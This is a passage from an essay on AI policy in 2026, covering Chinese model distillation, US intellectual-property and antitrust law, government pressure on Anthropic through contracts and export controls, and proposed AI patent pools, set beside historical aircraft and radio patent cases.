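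Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to improve Alibaba's Qwen model. Reuters found the project in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). This method, called distillation, cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and a developer using it still needs computing power.

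American intellectual property law offers little protection against distillation. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, explains why. Copyright covers a model's answers only if a person contributed enough to them. Distillation does not in itself use a patented method. A trade secret has to be secret, but anyone with an account can see the answers. Guan, in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*, adds that trade secret law allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it functions.

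OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models, but breaking a contract is not theft. Sokhansanj thinks a company has a better legal claim if it cuts off a developer's access and the developer uses false accounts to get back in. That may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of making distillation the core of their development strategy. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), said the Chinese government probably knew about it and described a gray market of resellers that helped the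 companies get around regional restrictions.

The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 first appeared. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but they could not have contributed to the original R1. Anthropic also attributes only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, compared with 13 million to MiniMax, yet Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek's models are among China's best.

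China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique and accused the United States of double standards, saying American companies had distilled Chinese models too. Chinese officials had made a similar defense to American officials in Chengdu in July. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

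The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally distill one another's models. But this does not address the complaint about fraudulent accounts.

It is also unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason these developers have narrowed the gap with American companies. Two people familiar with the developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

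American dye makers in 1919 had permission to use German inventions but nobody to teach them how. A company that distills Claude, by training its own model on Claude's answers, has the opposite problem because it can learn a lot from those answers but has no permission to use them this way. The owner of a valid patent on the technology could have asked a court to keep the resulting product out of the United States. An AI company can close the accounts it detects, but by then the other company already has the answers in its training data.

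### Many customers instead of one

The government had so much power over aircraft makers in 1917 because it was almost their only customer. AI companies also sell to businesses and the public, so they can earn money without government contracts.

A dispute in early 2026 tested this independence. The US government asked Anthropic to remove safeguards against using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Anthropic refused. The government then canceled Anthropic's contract, and OpenAI took it up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic is suing the US government for blacklisting it*. Anthropic could do without this customer, which an aircraft maker in 1917 could not. But the government could also replace Anthropic quickly, so the refusal did not leave it without AI.

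Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said officials had also threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private production for national defense. The label could also cost Anthropic private sales if military contractors stopped using Claude. Anthropic sued, and Amodei noted that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential to the country.

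Today's AI market is therefore closer to the aircraft market of 1915, when the American military was a minor customer, than to that of 1917. A government that buys little from a company can still pressure it, but has to rely more on its legal powers than on its purchases.

### From condemnation to export controls

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto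 AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

The government had used both legal threats and informal requests in the older cases:

| Government action | Legal power behind it | What the company stood to lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft patents, 1917 | Act of Congress allowing condemnation | Its patent, in return for compensation | Owners accepted a low royalty |
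| Navy's appeal to General Electric, 1919 | None that could stop the sale | A large order from Marconi | General Electric ended the talks |
| Early access to AI models, 2026 | Executive order for a voluntary framework | Up to 30 days of secrecy before release | Government has not published the details |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models, 2026 | Export controls | All sales of two models | Models unavailable for 19 days |

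The 1917 case helps explain why a voluntary framework can work. Wright-Martin signed a private agreement because Congress had made refusal risky. An AI developer that saw what happened to Anthropic has a similar reason to cooperate, even if the order does not require it.

Mass private demand can make this kind of threat stronger. In 1917 the government could withhold its own orders, but in 2026 it also stopped Anthropic from selling two models to everyone else. Such a ban costs a company more when it has more private customers, but those customers have reason to complain if the ban lasts.

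The government's aims were different, however. In 1917 officials wanted more companies to build aircraft and wanted to pay less for the patents. The 2026 measures affect when a finished model reaches customers but do not help a competitor build one. The developer also still owns the model, so the government does not have to buy anything.

The aircraft makers could also see what they were agreeing to, because the pool applied the same published terms to every member. In early November 2026, the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without the terms, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat all developers alike.

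### Buying out Marconi, keeping out China

The US Navy wanted to end British control of American radio, and General Electric wanted American Marconi's stations and patents. British Marconi sold its stake in American Marconi but kept a protected market of its own.

Security and commercial interests also overlap in the treatment of Chinese AI companies. The US government restricts their access to advanced chips and announced further limits in November 2026. American developers restrict access to their models by region, and SAIL has no Chinese members. Daniel Castro thinks SAIL could grow quickly. He told Scherer that without it, American companies might spend much of their time suing one another while their Chinese competitors did not.

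British Marconi is a poor comparison for China's leading AI developers. General Electric could buy Marconi's American business because it was in the United States, but the Chinese developers have their own models, patents and home market. Excluding them from American agreements still leaves them as competitors and gives them more reason to develop their own technology.

Domestic patents have no effect abroad, so they give neither side much power over what the other does at home. China now leads the world in AI patents granted, but Kasap finds that it still trails the United States and Japan in inventions patented at all three of the American, European and Japanese offices.

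On October 16, 2026, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases is exempt. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

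The proposal has something in common with the American navy's objection to selling alternators to Marconi, since both governments wanted to keep a valuable technology from strengthening a foreign competitor. But sending telegrams through an alternator did not teach anyone how to build one, whereas foreign customers who can query a restricted Chinese model over the internet could still distill it by training their own models on its answers.

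### Could a patent pool help regulate AI?

The US government promoted the aircraft pool to settle patent disputes and lower its own costs. Kasap suggests using pools instead to help small companies meet AI safety rules. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows certain official standards is presumed to comply with the law. But the standards contain thousands of specifications, and a driverless car also has to use patented standards for things like mobile data and video compression.

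Kasap's proposals include pooling the patents that companies must use to meet such connectivity standards. A pool called Avanci already licenses mobile data patents to car makers, but it has refused to license the companies that make the connected parts. Kasap wants AI developers at every stage of the supply chain to have access, and would base royalties on use. The royalty for a medical device that sends one reading a day would then be lower than for a car in constant contact with a network. Measuring use is technically possible, but patent owners are accustomed to charging for each product sold.

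The more ambitious proposal is a "Building Trustworthy AI" pool. It would collect patents on methods that make AI more accurate and secure, reduce bias, or help people oversee it, and would offer small companies packages suited to their needs. As a precedent, Kasap cites a group of university patents that the US Justice Department approved even though companies did not need all the patents to meet a standard.

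The main difficulty is that companies can satisfy the new AI standards in many ways. Some of the pool's patents would therefore be substitutes, and pooling substitutes can raise prices. Kasap recommends that independent experts check whether the patents complement each other and that owners stay free to license them separately, as Lerner and Tirole proposed. But a company that can comply using an unpatented method may not need the pool. A license to a method for detecting bias also does not supply the data or skill to use it well.

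The pool could make compliance cheaper for companies that wanted to join, but it would give regulators no power over a developer that stayed out. The aircraft pool served the government's purposes because owners who refused to cooperate could have lost their patents.

### When safety cooperation looks like a cartel

AI companies that cooperate on safety can face antitrust problems even if no patents are involved. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to coordinate on slowing AI development. He asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover some of the discussions. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

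Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies in a California federal court. They allege an illegal pact to shortchange paying customers, according to Euronews' *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026). *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) explains that the subscribers object to competitors agreeing to slow down together, not to a company slowing down by itself.

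The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, could affect how closely AI companies may work together, though it does not concern patents, copyright or licenses. The claim also resembles the Justice Department's 1972 suit against the aircraft pool, which accused competitors of agreeing to terms that made them less eager to innovate. The government had a written contract as evidence in that suit, while the subscribers rely on public statements and press reports, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). In one of these statements, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. This is good evidence that the companies were talking, but weaker evidence that any of them had promised to delay a product.

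The Trump administration called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning building defenses against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies seeking both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

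Most of the antitrust experts quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many thought official guidance would help. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

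OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun using an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about suspected distillation by Chinese competitors, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Sokhansanj supports limited antitrust protection for such sharing but opposes giving AI companies new property rights in their models' answers, which would help them keep out legitimate competitors.

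Sharing details of fraudulent accounts is easier to defend than agreeing on when to release a model, because the companies can still compete to build better models. But if one company wrongly reported a start-up customer for distillation, the start-up could lose access to all three companies' models, much as competing radio operators could not buy tubes when RCA refused to supply them.
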